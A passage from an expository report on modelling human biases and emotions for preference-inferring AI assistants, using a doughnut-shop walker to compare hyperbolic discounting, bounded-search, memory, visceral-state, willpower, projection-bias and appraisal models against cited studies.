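Replacing the maximum makes her allow for her own future slips. At β = 0.1, she values the shop door at 7.1 instead of 9 because she might go in by accident. But slips alone never make her go in more than half the time.

The illusion of control makes no difference on a street where every outcome is certain. If the café had a free table 80 per cent of the time, n = 2 would raise her estimate to 94 per cent. The formula raises the probability of whichever outcome is more likely, even if it is not the one she wants. It turns a 10 per cent chance of winning a lottery into about 1 per cent, although people usually overweight such small chances. It therefore suits someone who is too sure of a plan that will probably work, but not a hopeful gambler. Chan and colleagues model optimism separately, by shifting probability towards good outcomes.

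Changing the reward gives the doughnut a value of 2.20 − 1.61c and the café 3.33, so she prefers the café however loss-averse she is. More loss aversion only lowers the doughnut's value, because only the doughnut involves a loss. The formula also applies the logarithm to each step separately, so a pleasure of 8 is worth less than two pleasures of 4.

If she cares only about the peak, the doughnut scores 8 and the café 6, and she goes in. But then she would also have preferred the doughnut at the start, and a low γ has the same defect.

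A short horizon can make her change her mind, but in the wrong direction. With h = 5, the café is beyond her planning horizon when she sets out, so she heads for the doughnut. By the time she reaches the shop door, the café is within her horizon, so she walks on.

Apart from the horizon, these changes all fail for the same reason. The shop door has a single value V, which she uses both when she plans from a distance and when she stands there, so anything that makes the doughnut better at the door also makes it better in the plan. In a model of her change of mind, the value of the same choice has to depend on how far away she is when she considers it.

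### Keeping track of the delay

Hyperbolic discounting does this. An outcome at delay d gets the weight 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply she discounts. Evans and colleagues put it into a planning equation by carrying the delay along as an extra variable:

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[ EU(a′; s′, d + 1) ]

Here U is the utility of taking action a in state s, and E is the average over what may happen next. Each step she looks ahead adds one to d. When she actually acts, d is 0. With k = 1, her two options have these values:

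| | From the start | At the shop door |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 8/4 − 4/5 = 1.20 | 8/1 − 4/2 = 6.00 |
| Café | 3/6 + 6/7 = 1.36 | 3/3 + 6/4 = 2.50 |

She sets out for the café but goes in for the doughnut instead. Any value of k between about 0.31 and 4.8 produces this reversal. At k = 1, her preference changes long before she reaches the door. After one step, the doughnut is worth 1.67 and the café 1.60.

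Keeping track of the delay takes more computation, because the agent has to evaluate each state at several delays, so researchers have looked for ways to return to a one-step equation. Dividing by 1 + k at every step doesn't work, as Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) explain in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, because it produces exponential discounting. With k = 1, ten one-step waits reduce a reward to (1/2)¹⁰ of its size, or 0.001, as exponential discounting with γ = 0.5 would, whereas a single ten-step wait should reduce it to 1/11, or 0.09. Their solution averages many exponential discounters, each of which can use an ordinary one-step equation. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γᵈ for a delay of d steps is exactly 1/(1 + d).

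Chan and colleagues use another shortcut, which discounts by value instead of delay:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + V(s′) ] / [ 1 + kV(s′) ]

For a single reward R at delay d, this works out to R/(1 + kRd), so larger rewards lose their value faster. At k = 1, a pleasure of 8 three steps away is worth 0.32 instead of 2, and no reward three steps away can be worth more than a third. Negative values cause a worse problem, because the doughnut's regret of −4 makes the denominator −3, and the doughnut comes out at −1.33 at the door, where it should be most tempting.

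The formula comes from earlier work by William Alexander and Joshua Brown, whose version divides kV by the size of the expected reward. That restores the correct curve for a single reward, but the formula still predicts that each reward in a series raises the value of the others. Alexander and Brown tested this prediction with Zarr in *Discounting of reward sequences* (2014). They asked 25 people, mostly students, to make hypothetical choices between a sum of money now and three later payments of $1,000. Discounting each payment separately by 1/(1 + kd) and adding up the results fitted the choices better than the formula did. However, the answers were noisy, and plain exponential discounting was the best model for seven of the 25, more than any other model. Evans and colleagues use the separate sum.

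### Whether she sees it coming

The equation does not specify what the walker believes about her later choices. A naive walker assumes that at the door she will weigh things as she does now, so she works out her future choice a′ with the delay set to d + 1. She pictures herself at the door comparing 1.20 with 1.36, and therefore expects from the start to walk past. A sophisticated walker works out a′ with the delay set to 0. She pictures herself comparing 6 with 2.5, and knows that she will go in.

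If there is no other route, she ends up with the doughnut even if she knows she will give in. If a side street of the same length avoids the shop, the sophisticated walker takes it and the naive one sees no reason to. If the side street is one step longer, the café is worth only 1.18 by that route, slightly less than the doughnut, so the sophisticated walker takes the main street expecting to give in. With a milder k of 0.5, the detour is worth 2.08 and the doughnut 1.87, so she takes the detour. An agent that sees her ignore the longer side street should not conclude that she is naive.

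*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds a resolute planner, who makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it. In the paper's example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before a person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A resolute person joins and exercises, a naive one joins but goes home, and a sophisticated one never joins.

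Under exponential discounting all three do the same thing, and it is the only form of discounting that never produces such reversals. Skalse and Abate point out that under other forms, naive and sophisticated planning generally have no one-step equation. For sophisticated planning, the modeller also needs a rule for breaking ties, because a person who will be indifferent between two options later may care now which one she will pick. Skalse and Abate assume that she picks each with equal probability.

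Sophistication is an advantage when a task is unpleasant. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, study people who multiply whatever happens now by a factor b above 1, which is the same as a present-bias β of 1/b. Suppose b = 2 and a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday, writing it feels like 2, which is more than 1.5, so the naive person leaves it for Friday. On Friday it feels like 3, which is more than 2.25, so she leaves it for Saturday and spends 2.25 units. The sophisticated person knows on Thursday that she would put it off again on Friday, so she compares 2 with Saturday's 2.25 and writes the report at once.

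If the same numbers are rewards and she can take only one, foresight leaves her worse off. The naive person waits on Thursday because she expects to hold out for 2.25, then gives in on Friday and gets 1.5. The sophisticated person foresees that she will give in on Friday. She prefers 1 now to 1.5 later, so she takes the smallest reward on Thursday.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that both patterns can become extreme in longer tasks. A sophisticated person's cost is never more than b times the lowest possible, while a naive person's cost can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the report could wait ten days and its cost kept rising at the same rate, the naive person's cost would be about 58 units instead of 1. With rewards, the naive person always gets at least 1/b of the best total, while the sophisticated person may get an exponentially small share. These are worst cases,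 so a modeller can't infer from them how people usually fare.

Many people are probably partly naive, meaning they know they have a bias but misjudge its size. Kleinberg and colleagues found that, for tasks with costs, overestimating the bias is fairly safe, but even a slight underestimate can in the worst case be as bad as full naivety. To predict a partly naive person's behavior, an agent needs one parameter for the person's bias and another for what the person believes it to be.

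### Modelling the limit behind the error

All these equations describe a bias without explaining it. The alternative, in the spirit of resource rationality, is to model the limit that causes the bias, such as too little time to think or a poor memory.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, do this for limited search. They object that in a Boltzmann model the chance of an error depends only on what the options are worth. Someone who can find the better exit in a simple maze but not in a complicated one has the same options in both, so the model predicts the same behaviour. Their model gives the person a budget m, the number of steps for which she searches before acting:

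π(a | s) = Σₘ p(m | η) × πₘ(a | s)

Here πₘ is what she would do after m steps of search, and η describes how often she has each budget. She roughly estimates the value of everything beyond her search, whereas someone with Chan and colleagues' horizon treats it as worthless.

The sum would take a lot of computation if every budget needed its own search. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using search methods that can stop at any point and still return an answer, so one long search supplies the answers for all the shorter ones. According to MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, the idea came from studies of chess players, which found that players think less before simple moves and that stronger players plan for longer in difficult positions.

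In a simulated maze, the budget model predicted 44 per cent of the next moves and a Boltzmann model 20 per cent. The budget model had an advantage in this test because it also generated the data. With real people the gains were small. In a game where a speaker describes a colour so that a listener can pick it out, the budget model correctly identified 84.0 per cent of the colours and the Boltzmann model 83.9 per cent when the researchers grouped players by skill. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the budget model did slightly worse. In chess it predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, against 43.8 per cent for a model that varied how much players relied on search instead of how long they searched.

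In chess, the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, as they should if they measure how much people think.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a person who plans well but forgets. At each step, her memory of everything she has seen and done passes through a process f with a personal parameter θ:

h̃ₜ ~ f_θ(h̃ₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

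The tilde marks a remembered history as opposed to the true one, oₜ is what she observes now, and aₜ₋₁ is her last action. She then forms her belief about the world by applying Bayes' rule to what she remembers,

b̃ₜ(s) = p(s | h̃ₜ)

and picks actions with probability proportional to exp(τ × Q(b̃ₜ, a; θ)), where τ plays the part of β in Boltzmann rationality. Her reasoning is sound, but the history it starts from may be wrong. An ordinary Bayesian can update yesterday's belief with today's observation. This person cannot, because an old memory may have changed overnight, so the model recomputes her belief from the whole remembered history at every step.

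Zhu and colleagues simulated this in a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T holds the reward. At every step, each memory of having seen the object has a probability θ of turning into a default value. With θ = 0, the simulated person looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. With θ = 0.4, she takes several looks before leaving, which makes sense because a single memory has only a 22 per cent chance of surviving three steps. With θ = 0.7, she forgets on the way and goes back to check. With θ = 1, she guesses without looking.

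In the model, the extra looks are the best policy for someone who forgets, because Q takes her own θ into account. She is therefore sophisticated about her memory, although an observer who assumes perfect memory would see the extra looks as wasted steps. A naive forgetter would trust herself to remember and leave after one look, so modelling her would require a different Q. The study has no human participants, and Zhu and colleagues accept that their simple form of forgetting probably cannot capture realistic, sophisticated agents.

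### Which model to trust in a new setting

Forgetting can also send the walker into the doughnut shop. Suppose she does not discount at all, but may forget on the way how satisfied the café meal leaves her, and counts a forgotten satisfaction as 0. If she has forgotten by the time she reaches the doughnut shop's door, the café seems worth 3 and the doughnut 4, so she goes in. If she forgets with probability 0.37 at each step, this happens on three mornings out of four.

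On this street, a hyperbolic walker with some random error could produce the same record. The two models predict different behavior when something changes. A reminder at the door of how good the café is would stop the forgetful walker but not the hyperbolic one, who already knows. If the doughnut shop moves to one step beyond the café, the hyperbolic walker reaches the café first and eats there, because at that point she values its meal at 6 and the doughnut at 2.67. The forgetful walker has usually forgotten how good the café is by then and walks on to the doughnut.

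An altered equation is therefore a good choice when the new setting changes the options, their timing or their rewards but not the cause of the bias. It has few parameters, which helps when the agent has seen only a few of the person's choices. When the new setting changes how hard the problem is, how long the person has or what she can look up, a model of the limit behind the bias should predict better if it has the right limit. With the wrong limit, it can predict worse than an altered equation.

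In choices about delayed money, it is easy to mistake errors in working out values for impatience. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, asked people to value payments such as $50 in 12 months, and also $50 that shrinks by 4 per cent 12 times and is then paid at once. The second involves no waiting and has a correct answer, $30.64. People's choices followed nearly the same hyperbolic pattern in both tasks. Fitting the usual present-bias model to the version without delays gave a β of 0.85, which would normally count as clear evidence of impatience. Enke and colleagues attribute about 85 per cent of the hyperbolic pattern in their data to errors in working out values. Someone who fitted the discount parameter k to such choices would probably predict badly once a bank's website displayed the present value of each option.

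In another test, however, people became more patient when the researchers delayed both payments by the same amount of time. This change was unrelated to how unsure they were of their answers, and it did not appear in the tasks without delays. The walker's reversal is of this kind, so a model of temptation is still reasonable for her.

There is little direct evidence on whether budgets fitted in one setting predict behaviour in another. Jacob and colleagues fitted a separate set of budgets for each time limit in chess. They did not use the budgets from slow games to predict play in fast ones, which is the kind of prediction an agent in a new setting would have to make.

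### Biases that do not fit the equation

"Bias" is a name for several kinds of formal object, and a Bellman equation has a place for only some of them.

| Bias | What the model has to change |
|---|---|
| Random slips | The rule for choosing an action |
| Limited search | The prediction of consequences |
| Availability | The use of information she already has |
| Weakness of will | The weights on her different wants |
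| Prejudice she would like to lose | Something with the form of a preference |
| Drift towards extreme videos | The preferences themselves, over time |

The equation can represent slips and limited search directly. To represent availability, the modeller has to include beliefs as well as states, as in the memory model, or take the maximum only over the actions that come to mind. For framing, the modeller has to make the wording part of the state, because otherwise "200 saved" and "400 dead" out of 600 people are the same state and have the same value.

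Prejudice is harder to distinguish from a preference. An employer who marks down applicants from one group, but wishes he did not, behaves exactly like one who wants fewer of them on his staff. A model would represent either one as a term in the reward function r. Loss aversion has the same ambiguity, because a person who feels losses c times as strongly and plans perfectly for those feelings makes the same choices as one who mistakenly counts them c times over. Defining her real preferences as what she would choose without her biases is circular if the modeller also defines a bias as a departure from her real preferences.

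The videos break a different assumption, that what a person wants stays fixed. A recommender system that keeps showing someone slightly more extreme material may exploit her availability and confirmation biases at each step, but it ends up changing what she wants. An equation with a fixed r can describe each click but not that change.

One can model a person's inner conflict by treating her as several agents, each with its own reward function, limits on reasoning and way of updating beliefs. The agents share the set of actions that occur to her, and a weighting function sets how much each agent counts, depending on what she has just perceived. The walker might have one agent that values the moment of eating and another that values how she feels afterwards. If the first has weight w, the doughnut is worth 8w − 4(1 − w) and the café 3w + 6(1 − w), so she chooses the doughnut when w is above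 two-thirds. The smell at the door could raise w above that level. Unlike the hyperbolic model, this one predicts that the same smell at the start of the street would make her plan on the doughnut.

A fuller version adds her wishes about herself, such as wanting to be someone who keeps to her plans, and moments of reflection in which these wishes change the weights. Such a model can describe almost anyone, which makes it hard to test. It also leaves an assistant with several reward functions and no rule for choosing among them. The weights predict which one will determine what she does at the door, but she may want the assistant to follow a different one.

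## Adding emotion to the model

The hyperbolic walker gives in to the doughnut at the shop door every morning, whether or not she has had breakfast. A real person would probably find it harder to resist on an empty stomach. Hunger, fear, anger, pain and craving are visceral states, which change what a person wants while they last. A model without them cannot explain why the same person resists one day and not the next.

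The model already includes some emotion. The regret that follows the doughnut, with a utility of −4, is what Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, call an expected emotion. She will feel it when the outcome arrives, but at the door she only anticipates it, so an ordinary utility represents it well enough. An ordinary utility is not enough for feelings at the moment of choice, because they can change how much she values each option, what she thinks she will want later, which actions come to mind, which outcomes she focuses on and how far ahead she looks.

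### Hunger at the shop door

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, puts visceral states into the utility function:

U = Σₜ u(xₜ, aₜ, t)

Here xₜ is what a person consumes at time t, and aₜ lists how hungry, frightened, angry or in pain she is at that time. Loewenstein distinguishes these states from tastes. Hunger, for example, makes someone worse off even if she eats the same things, rises and falls much faster than her tastes, and depends on circumstances such as a smell. His central claim is that people give too much weight to their current states and too little to their future ones.

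We can apply this to the walker by leaving out discounting and letting hunger multiply the arrival utility of any food within reach by 1 + h. At the door, the doughnut is worth 8(1 + h) − 4 and the café, still two steps away, is worth 9, so she prefers the doughnut once h exceeds 0.625. At h = 1 the doughnut is worth 12, and with a Boltzmann β of 0.5 the probability that she goes in is 0.82, up from 0.08 without hunger. At the start of the street no food is within reach, so she still plans to go to the café.

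Hyperbolic discounting also produces this reversal, but Loewenstein thinks it is the wrong explanation for much impulsive behaviour. It does not explain why people are more impulsive about food, sex and drugs than about other goods. It also does not explain why shops pump the smell of baking into a mall, since the smell does not change how soon anyone can have a cookie. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could have a small treat at once or a better one if they waited. They found waiting harder when either treat was in front of them, even the one they were waiting for. A photograph of the treats helped them wait.

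Loewenstein also relies on a 1984 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski of pregnant women deciding about anaesthesia. Most said beforehand that they wanted to avoid it, and most changed their minds once labour began. If they had simply discounted hyperbolically, some should have changed their minds as the date approached, but none did. Steep enough discounting could delay every reversal until labour, so the timing is at best suggestive evidence against hyperbolic discounting. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, which counts against the idea that the women were just learning how much labour hurts.

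The hungry walker may not be making a mistake. She will still be hungry when she reaches the café, and food will be within reach there, so the meal will be worth 3(1 + h) + 6. At h = 1, both meals are worth 12. When h is between 0.625 and 1, she goes in for the doughnut although the café meal would please her more, even while she is hungry. Above 1, the doughnut is the better meal, provided that the extra pleasure of eating while hungry counts towards her good. Loewenstein distinguishes the value that a person's behaviour implies from the value she regards as in her own interest, and holds that intense states widen the gap. An agent that only watches her at the door cannot measure that gap.

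### The cost of resisting

Hunger may also leave her judgement of the meals unchanged and make it unpleasant to act on that judgement. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, in *Animal Spirits*, model behaviour as the joint result of a deliberative system, which pursues a person's broader goals, and an affective system of emotions and drives. The deliberative system chooses, but it has to spend willpower to depart from what the affective system wants. In simplified notation, it picks the action x that maximises

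V(x) = U(x) − ρ × [M(x*) − M(x)]

where U is the deliberate value of the action, M is the strength of the affective pull towards it, x* is the action with the strongest pull, and ρ is the price of willpower. The price goes up when a person is tired or distracted.

Suppose the affective system responds only to pleasure within reach, so that going in has a pull of 8 and walking on has none. Going in takes no willpower and is worth 4. Walking on is worth 9 − 8ρ. She gives in once ρ exceeds 0.625, the same threshold as for hunger, because subtracting 8ρ from the café's value has the same effect on the comparison as adding 8h to the doughnut's.

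The two models differ when she resists. If h is 0.5, she walks past the shop and enjoys a café meal with no loss of utility. If ρ is 0.5, she also walks past, but the effort of resisting lowers the value of her morning from 9 to 5. An assistant could spare her that effort by sending her down a side street, even though she eats the same meal either way. To find out which model fits, it could offer her a slightly longer route that avoids the shop on mornings when she would have resisted anyway. She has a reason to accept only if resisting takes effort.

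In *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, Shiv and Fedorikhin tested how distraction affects choice by asking students to memorise a two-digit or seven-digit number, then walk to another room and choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad on the way. About six in ten of those memorising seven digits took the cake, against about four in ten of those memorising two. The difference disappeared when the researchers used photographs instead of real food. These results fit the idea that real cake is strongly tempting and that people need some spare attention to resist it. They also agree with Mischel's finding about photographs.

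There is much less support for the idea that willpower runs down with use. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues had 23 laboratories test 2,141 participants to see whether one task requiring self-control weakens performance on the next. They found an effect close to zero. A modeller can therefore let ρ rise with a competing task but should not let it rise through the day just because the person has resisted other temptations. *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation* (Bhatia, O'Donoghue and Loewenstein, 2015) developed the two-system approach further and applied it to choices over time and concern for other people.

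Emotion can also help people resist temptation. In *We Can Do This the Easy Way or the Hard Way*, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2006) argue that people train themselves to feel guilt or fear when they give in, which turns a delayed harm into an immediate one. The hungry walker with h = 1 values the doughnut at 12 and the café at 9, so guilt of more than 3 at the door would keep her out. With guilt of 2, she would still go in and would feel both the guilt and the later regret. They call this consuming "the hard way", and they think it is common because people cannot limit guilt to the temptations they want to resist. A dieter, for example, comes to feel guilty about ordinary meals too. A model that treats guilt only as a useful correction leaves out this harm.

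### Predicting how one will feel

The walker who plans her route at home has to imagine how hungry she will be at the shop. People tend to imagine that they will feel much as they do now. In 2003 Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin called this projection bias and gave it a formula:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

Here ũ is the utility a person now in state s′ predicts she will get from consuming c in a later state s. At α = 0 she predicts correctly, and at α = 1 she assumes her state will not change. The classic example is someone who shops for the week while hungry and buys too much.

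If the walker is not hungry when she sets out but will have h = 1 at the door, the doughnut will seem worth 12 when she gets there. She predicts a value of 12 − 8α. When α is above 0.375, her prediction is below 9, so she expects to walk past. Projection bias makes her naive about her temptation, for a reason unrelated to discounting. Conversely, if she is hungry now but will have eaten by then, she overestimates how tempting the shop will be.

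Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested this in 1998 by asking office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Some deliveries were due at a time of day when people are usually hungry, and others soon after lunch.

| | Will be hungry at delivery | Will have eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% chose an unhealthy snack | 42% |
| Had eaten when choosing | 56% | 26% |

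Choices shifted by an average of 33 percentage points with future hunger, which should matter, and by an average of 19 points with present hunger, which should not. If both act on choices in proportion to their weights in the formula, α is 19/(19 + 33), or about 0.37. At that value, the walker's prediction of 12 − 8α is barely above 9, so a small change in α could change whether she foresees the temptation.

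People make the same kind of error outside the laboratory. In 2007 Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang studied catalogue orders for cold-weather items. Customers were about 4 per cent more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it.

The gap between prediction and behaviour may be much larger for stronger states. Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The heat of the moment*, asked 35 male students questions about sexual decisions either in a neutral state or while sexually aroused. On a scale from 0 for no to 100 for yes, the average answer to whether they would always use a condom with a new partner of unknown history was 88 in the neutral state and 69 when aroused. Willingness to tell a woman they loved her to improve their chances of having sex rose from 30 to 51. The sample was small and the choices hypothetical, so the exact figures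 should not go into a model. But if an agent asks calm people what they would do when excited, their answers will probably be wrong in a predictable direction.

### Urges and attention in a decision tree

All these models change the values that go into a calculation. *Representing Irrationality in Game Theory* (Lee, 2023) adds ways for emotion to influence the action directly. In its example, a police officer stops someone, who can argue, flee or surrender. Calculating backwards through the decision tree gives arguing and surrendering a value of −2 each, because the officer will make an arrest either way. Fleeing succeeds only one time in five and is worth less. A rational person is therefore indifferent between arguing and surrendering, and never flees.

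Lee first makes the choice probabilistic, with a formula equivalent to Boltzmann rationality, so that the person occasionally flees. Lee then applies exponential discounting over levels of the tree instead of time. This makes arguing look better than surrendering, because it delays the arrest by one level.

The emotional part begins with an urge vector for each emotion, a list of the probabilities with which someone wholly in its grip would take each action. A person in a panic might nearly always flee and an enraged one nearly always argue. If she feels a mixture, one averages the vectors in proportion to the strength of each emotion. The result then mixes with her deliberate choice:

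p(action) = (1 − ε) × p_deliberate(action) + ε × urge(action)

The weight ε is her emotionality, from 0 for a wholly deliberate choice to 1 for a wholly emotional one.

Suppose hunger alone would send the walker into the shop 90 per cent of the time. Her deliberate probability of going in, at β = 0.5, is 0.08. Mixing the two with ε = 0.5 makes her probability of going in 0.49. If her feeling is instead 70 per cent hunger and 30 per cent guilt, and guilt alone would send her in only 10 per cent of the time, the combined urge is 0.66 and the final probability is 0.37.

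An urge vector gives a modeller a simple way to represent actions that come to mind unbidden, but it applies only to the actions it lists. If the shop starts selling fruit, the visceral model can compute a value for it, while the urge model needs a new vector.

Lee represents emotional fixation separately, with salience weights on outcomes. Each emotion has a set of weights that add up to 1. An angry person attends most to being arrested or seized, and a frightened one also thinks of escape. The weights change the utilities by more as emotionality rises. At ε = 0 the utilities stay as they were, and at ε = 1 each is multiplied by its weight. One formula that does this is

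u′(o) = u(o) × [1 − ε + ε × s(o)]

where s(o) is the weight on outcome o. Let the walker's hunger put a weight of 0.7 on the pleasure of the doughnut and 0.1 on each of the regret, the café's first pleasure and its later satisfaction. At ε = 0.5, the doughnut is worth 4.6 and the café 4.95. Above about 0.54 the doughnut wins, mainly because the café has faded from her mind.

Weights that add up to 1 cause two technical problems. First, they shrink every utility. At full emotionality, a person whose attention is spread evenly over four outcomes acts as if each mattered a quarter as much, so her probability of going in rises from 0.08 to 0.35 even though nothing has caught her attention. Second, splitting an outcome into several smaller ones would change the prediction. Multiplying each weight by the number of outcomes fixes only the first problem.

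Emotion may also shorten the planning horizon, and Lee suggests making the discount factor depend on emotionality. Unlike a fixed factor, one that drops when the walker smells the doughnuts can make her change her mind. If γ is 1 at the start of the street and falls below 0.79 at the doughnut shop's door, she plans to go to the café but goes in for doughnuts instead.

There is some evidence that emotion can make people more impatient, though the effect depends on the emotion. Jennifer Lerner, Ye Li and Elke Weber reported in 2013 that people they had made sad accepted 13 to 34 per cent less money to avoid waiting three months for it. Disgust had no such effect. Loewenstein expects hunger to make people more impatient for food but not for money. A single discount factor for all rewards would therefore suit sadness better than hunger.

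Lee presents these additions as a way to capture the qualitative features of real behaviour, but had not tested any of them against it. The numbers in the urge and salience vectors are assumptions in both the police and walker examples.

### Feeling against reasoning

BayesAct, a model built on sociological theory, takes its numbers for feelings from surveys. It starts from the finding that people in the same culture largely agree on how words feel along three dimensions: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. On these scales "doctor" scores 2.7, 3.0 and 0.23. If a doctor harasses a patient, he seems much worse than a doctor should, and people try to remove the mismatch, perhaps by stepping in to stop him or by deciding that he is not what they took him for.

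Hoey, MacKinnon and Schröder (2021), in *Denotative and connotative management of uncertainty*, combine this felt meaning with ordinary reasoning about probabilities. They link a label x to a feeling y by

G(x, y) ∝ exp(−(y − M(x))² / σ²)

where M(x) is the average feeling that surveys report for the label, and σ sets how loosely labels and feelings go together. A person's belief about both is then proportional to G(x, y) × p(x) × p(y). Whichever of the two she was less sure of, the label or the feeling, gives way more.

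In their example, someone sees a woman in a white coat and must judge whether she is a nurse or a doctor. On the scale of strength, "nurse" scores 1.9 and "doctor" 3.0. She then gives an order, which makes her seem more powerful, at around 3.5. Under one simulation's settings, an observer who was 99 per cent sure that she was a nurse remains 97 per cent sure, while one who thought the two equally likely now puts the probability of "nurse" at only about a quarter. Feeling therefore has the most influence on people who are uncertain. Here it helps by working against a stereotype about women in hospitals, but it could just as well reinforce the stereotype.

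Hoey and colleagues also simulate an experiment that Kees van den Bos published in 2001. He asked half the participants to think about feeling uncertain, then let only some people in each half voice an opinion on how to divide a payment. Having no voice upset people more if they had been thinking about uncertainty. The simulation represents the participants who had thought about uncertainty as "anxious students" and the others as "students". Being able to speak improves the predicted emotion by 0.4 points on the good–bad scale for the student and by about 3 for the anxious student.

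That matches the pattern, but Hoey and colleagues chose the labels themselves, and described having a voice as "compromising" with another student. The calculation also uses only the older theory of feelings, so it does not test the balance between feeling and reasoning that is new in BayesAct. An earlier paper, *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (Hoey and MacKinnon, 2019), draws a more testable prediction from that balance: people should cooperate more when a social situation is hard to predict, because they fall back on shared expectations. The model adds little for the walker unless someone else is involved, such as a friend behind the counter whom the walker would feel rude passing.

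Physicist Vyacheslav Yukalov has taken a different route. In a long review, Yukalov (2023), in *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence*, compares models of emotional choice that borrow the mathematics of quantum theory with ones that do not, and concludes that ordinary probability is enough. Yukalov and Yukalova (2026), in *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks*, use this formula:

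p(A) = f(A) + q(A)

The first term is the probability of choosing option A based on its usefulness alone, which in the simplest case is A's share of the total expected utility. The second is A's emotional attraction, and the attractions of all the options add up to zero. If a modeller knows nothing about the people involved, the attraction is +0.25 for the more attractive of two options and −0.25 for the other. These are the midpoints of the possible ranges when f is also unknown and set to one half.

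For lotteries, the more attractive option is the one with the higher sum of u(x) × 30^p over its outcomes, where p is the probability of outcome x. This rule strongly favours near-certain prizes. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, people choose between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a slightly higher expected value and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Based on usefulness alone, the model would predict an almost even split. Because the rule makes the certain option more attractive, the model predicts that 75 per cent will choose it, and 82 per cent of the original subjects did. Across 18 lotteries from the 1979 paper, the average size of the attraction was 0.27, and in a later set of 134 decisions it was 0.22.

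Yukalov and Yukalova regard these results as strong support for a model that needs no fitting. The average is close to 0.25, but they calculate attraction by subtracting usefulness from the observed choices rather than by measuring emotion, so it includes every influence on people other than expected value. Loss aversion, probability weighting or trouble with the arithmetic would leave the same remainder. The number 30 also comes from an assumption about when people switch from a safe prize to one ten times larger and ten times less likely.

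In the walker's case, the doughnut's probability based on usefulness is 4/13, or 0.31. The lottery rule, applied to two certain outcomes, makes the café more attractive and lowers the doughnut's probability to 0.06. A modeller who thinks the smell matters can instead treat the doughnut as more attractive, which raises its probability to 0.56. The formula has no variable for how hungry she is.

One way to distinguish these models is to change the value of the café meal. The table shows the probability of going in at the door when the meal is worth 9, as before, and when it is worth 20. The first four rows use β = 0.5.

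| Model | Café worth 9 | Café worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion | 0.08 | below 0.001 |
| Hunger, h = 1 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Urge vector, ε = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Salience weights, ε = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Attraction of +0.25 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

A much better café will get her past the door if hunger changes what she values, but it will hardly matter if hunger triggers an urge. The urge resembles Loewenstein's description of people with phobias, who know that what they fear is harmless but cannot act on that knowledge. An agent could start by modelling everyday temptations as changes in what a person values, and switch to modelling them as urges if better alternatives have no effect.

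### Where the feeling comes from

So far the modeller has supplied a number for the strength of each emotion. Appraisal models instead calculate it from what has happened. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a design in which an agent assesses an event against its context, which produces an internal emotional state that then influences learning, inference and decisions. A simple rule might make fear proportional to how bad an outcome is multiplied by how likely it seems, and allow anger only when there is someone to blame. Many designers use such states to guide the agent's own behaviour, but an assistant that only needs to understand the walker can run the same calculation inside its model of her.

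Appraisal also explains why a single scale from bad to good moods is not enough. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, and anger with a sense of certainty and control. Fear should therefore make the world look riskier, and anger safer. Lerner and colleagues tested this on a representative sample of 973 Americans in the weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001. They used news material and a writing task about the attacks to heighten fear in some participants and anger in others. The frightened group estimated higher risks and planned more precautions than the angry group.

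These feelings were at least related to many of the risks. Lerner and Keltner had earlier found the same difference when the emotion was incidental, meaning its source was unrelated to the judgement. Students who wrote about things that made them angry were more optimistic about their own futures than students who wrote about their fears.

A 2020 meta-analysis by Shir Wake and colleagues pooled 68 samples totalling 9,544 people and found that fear is associated with less risk-taking and higher estimates of risk, with an average correlation of 0.22. Results varied widely, and the link was stronger in people with anxiety disorders. A modeller could represent fear by raising the odds a person gives to bad outcomes. If fear doubles the odds, a 10 per cent chance becomes about 18 per cent. A correlation of 0.22 leaves about 95 per cent of the variation between people unexplained, so an agent should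 not infer much about someone's risk-taking from a frightened tone of voice alone. Hopes can also distort probabilities, but by giving a person a motive to believe something.

Moods last longer than emotions and have less to do with any one event. In 2014 Robb Rutledge and colleagues had 26 people choose between certain and risky amounts of money and asked them every few choices how happy they were. The answers fitted this equation:

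happiness(t) = w₀ + Σⱼ γ^(t−j) × [w₁CRⱼ + w₂EVⱼ + w₃RPEⱼ]

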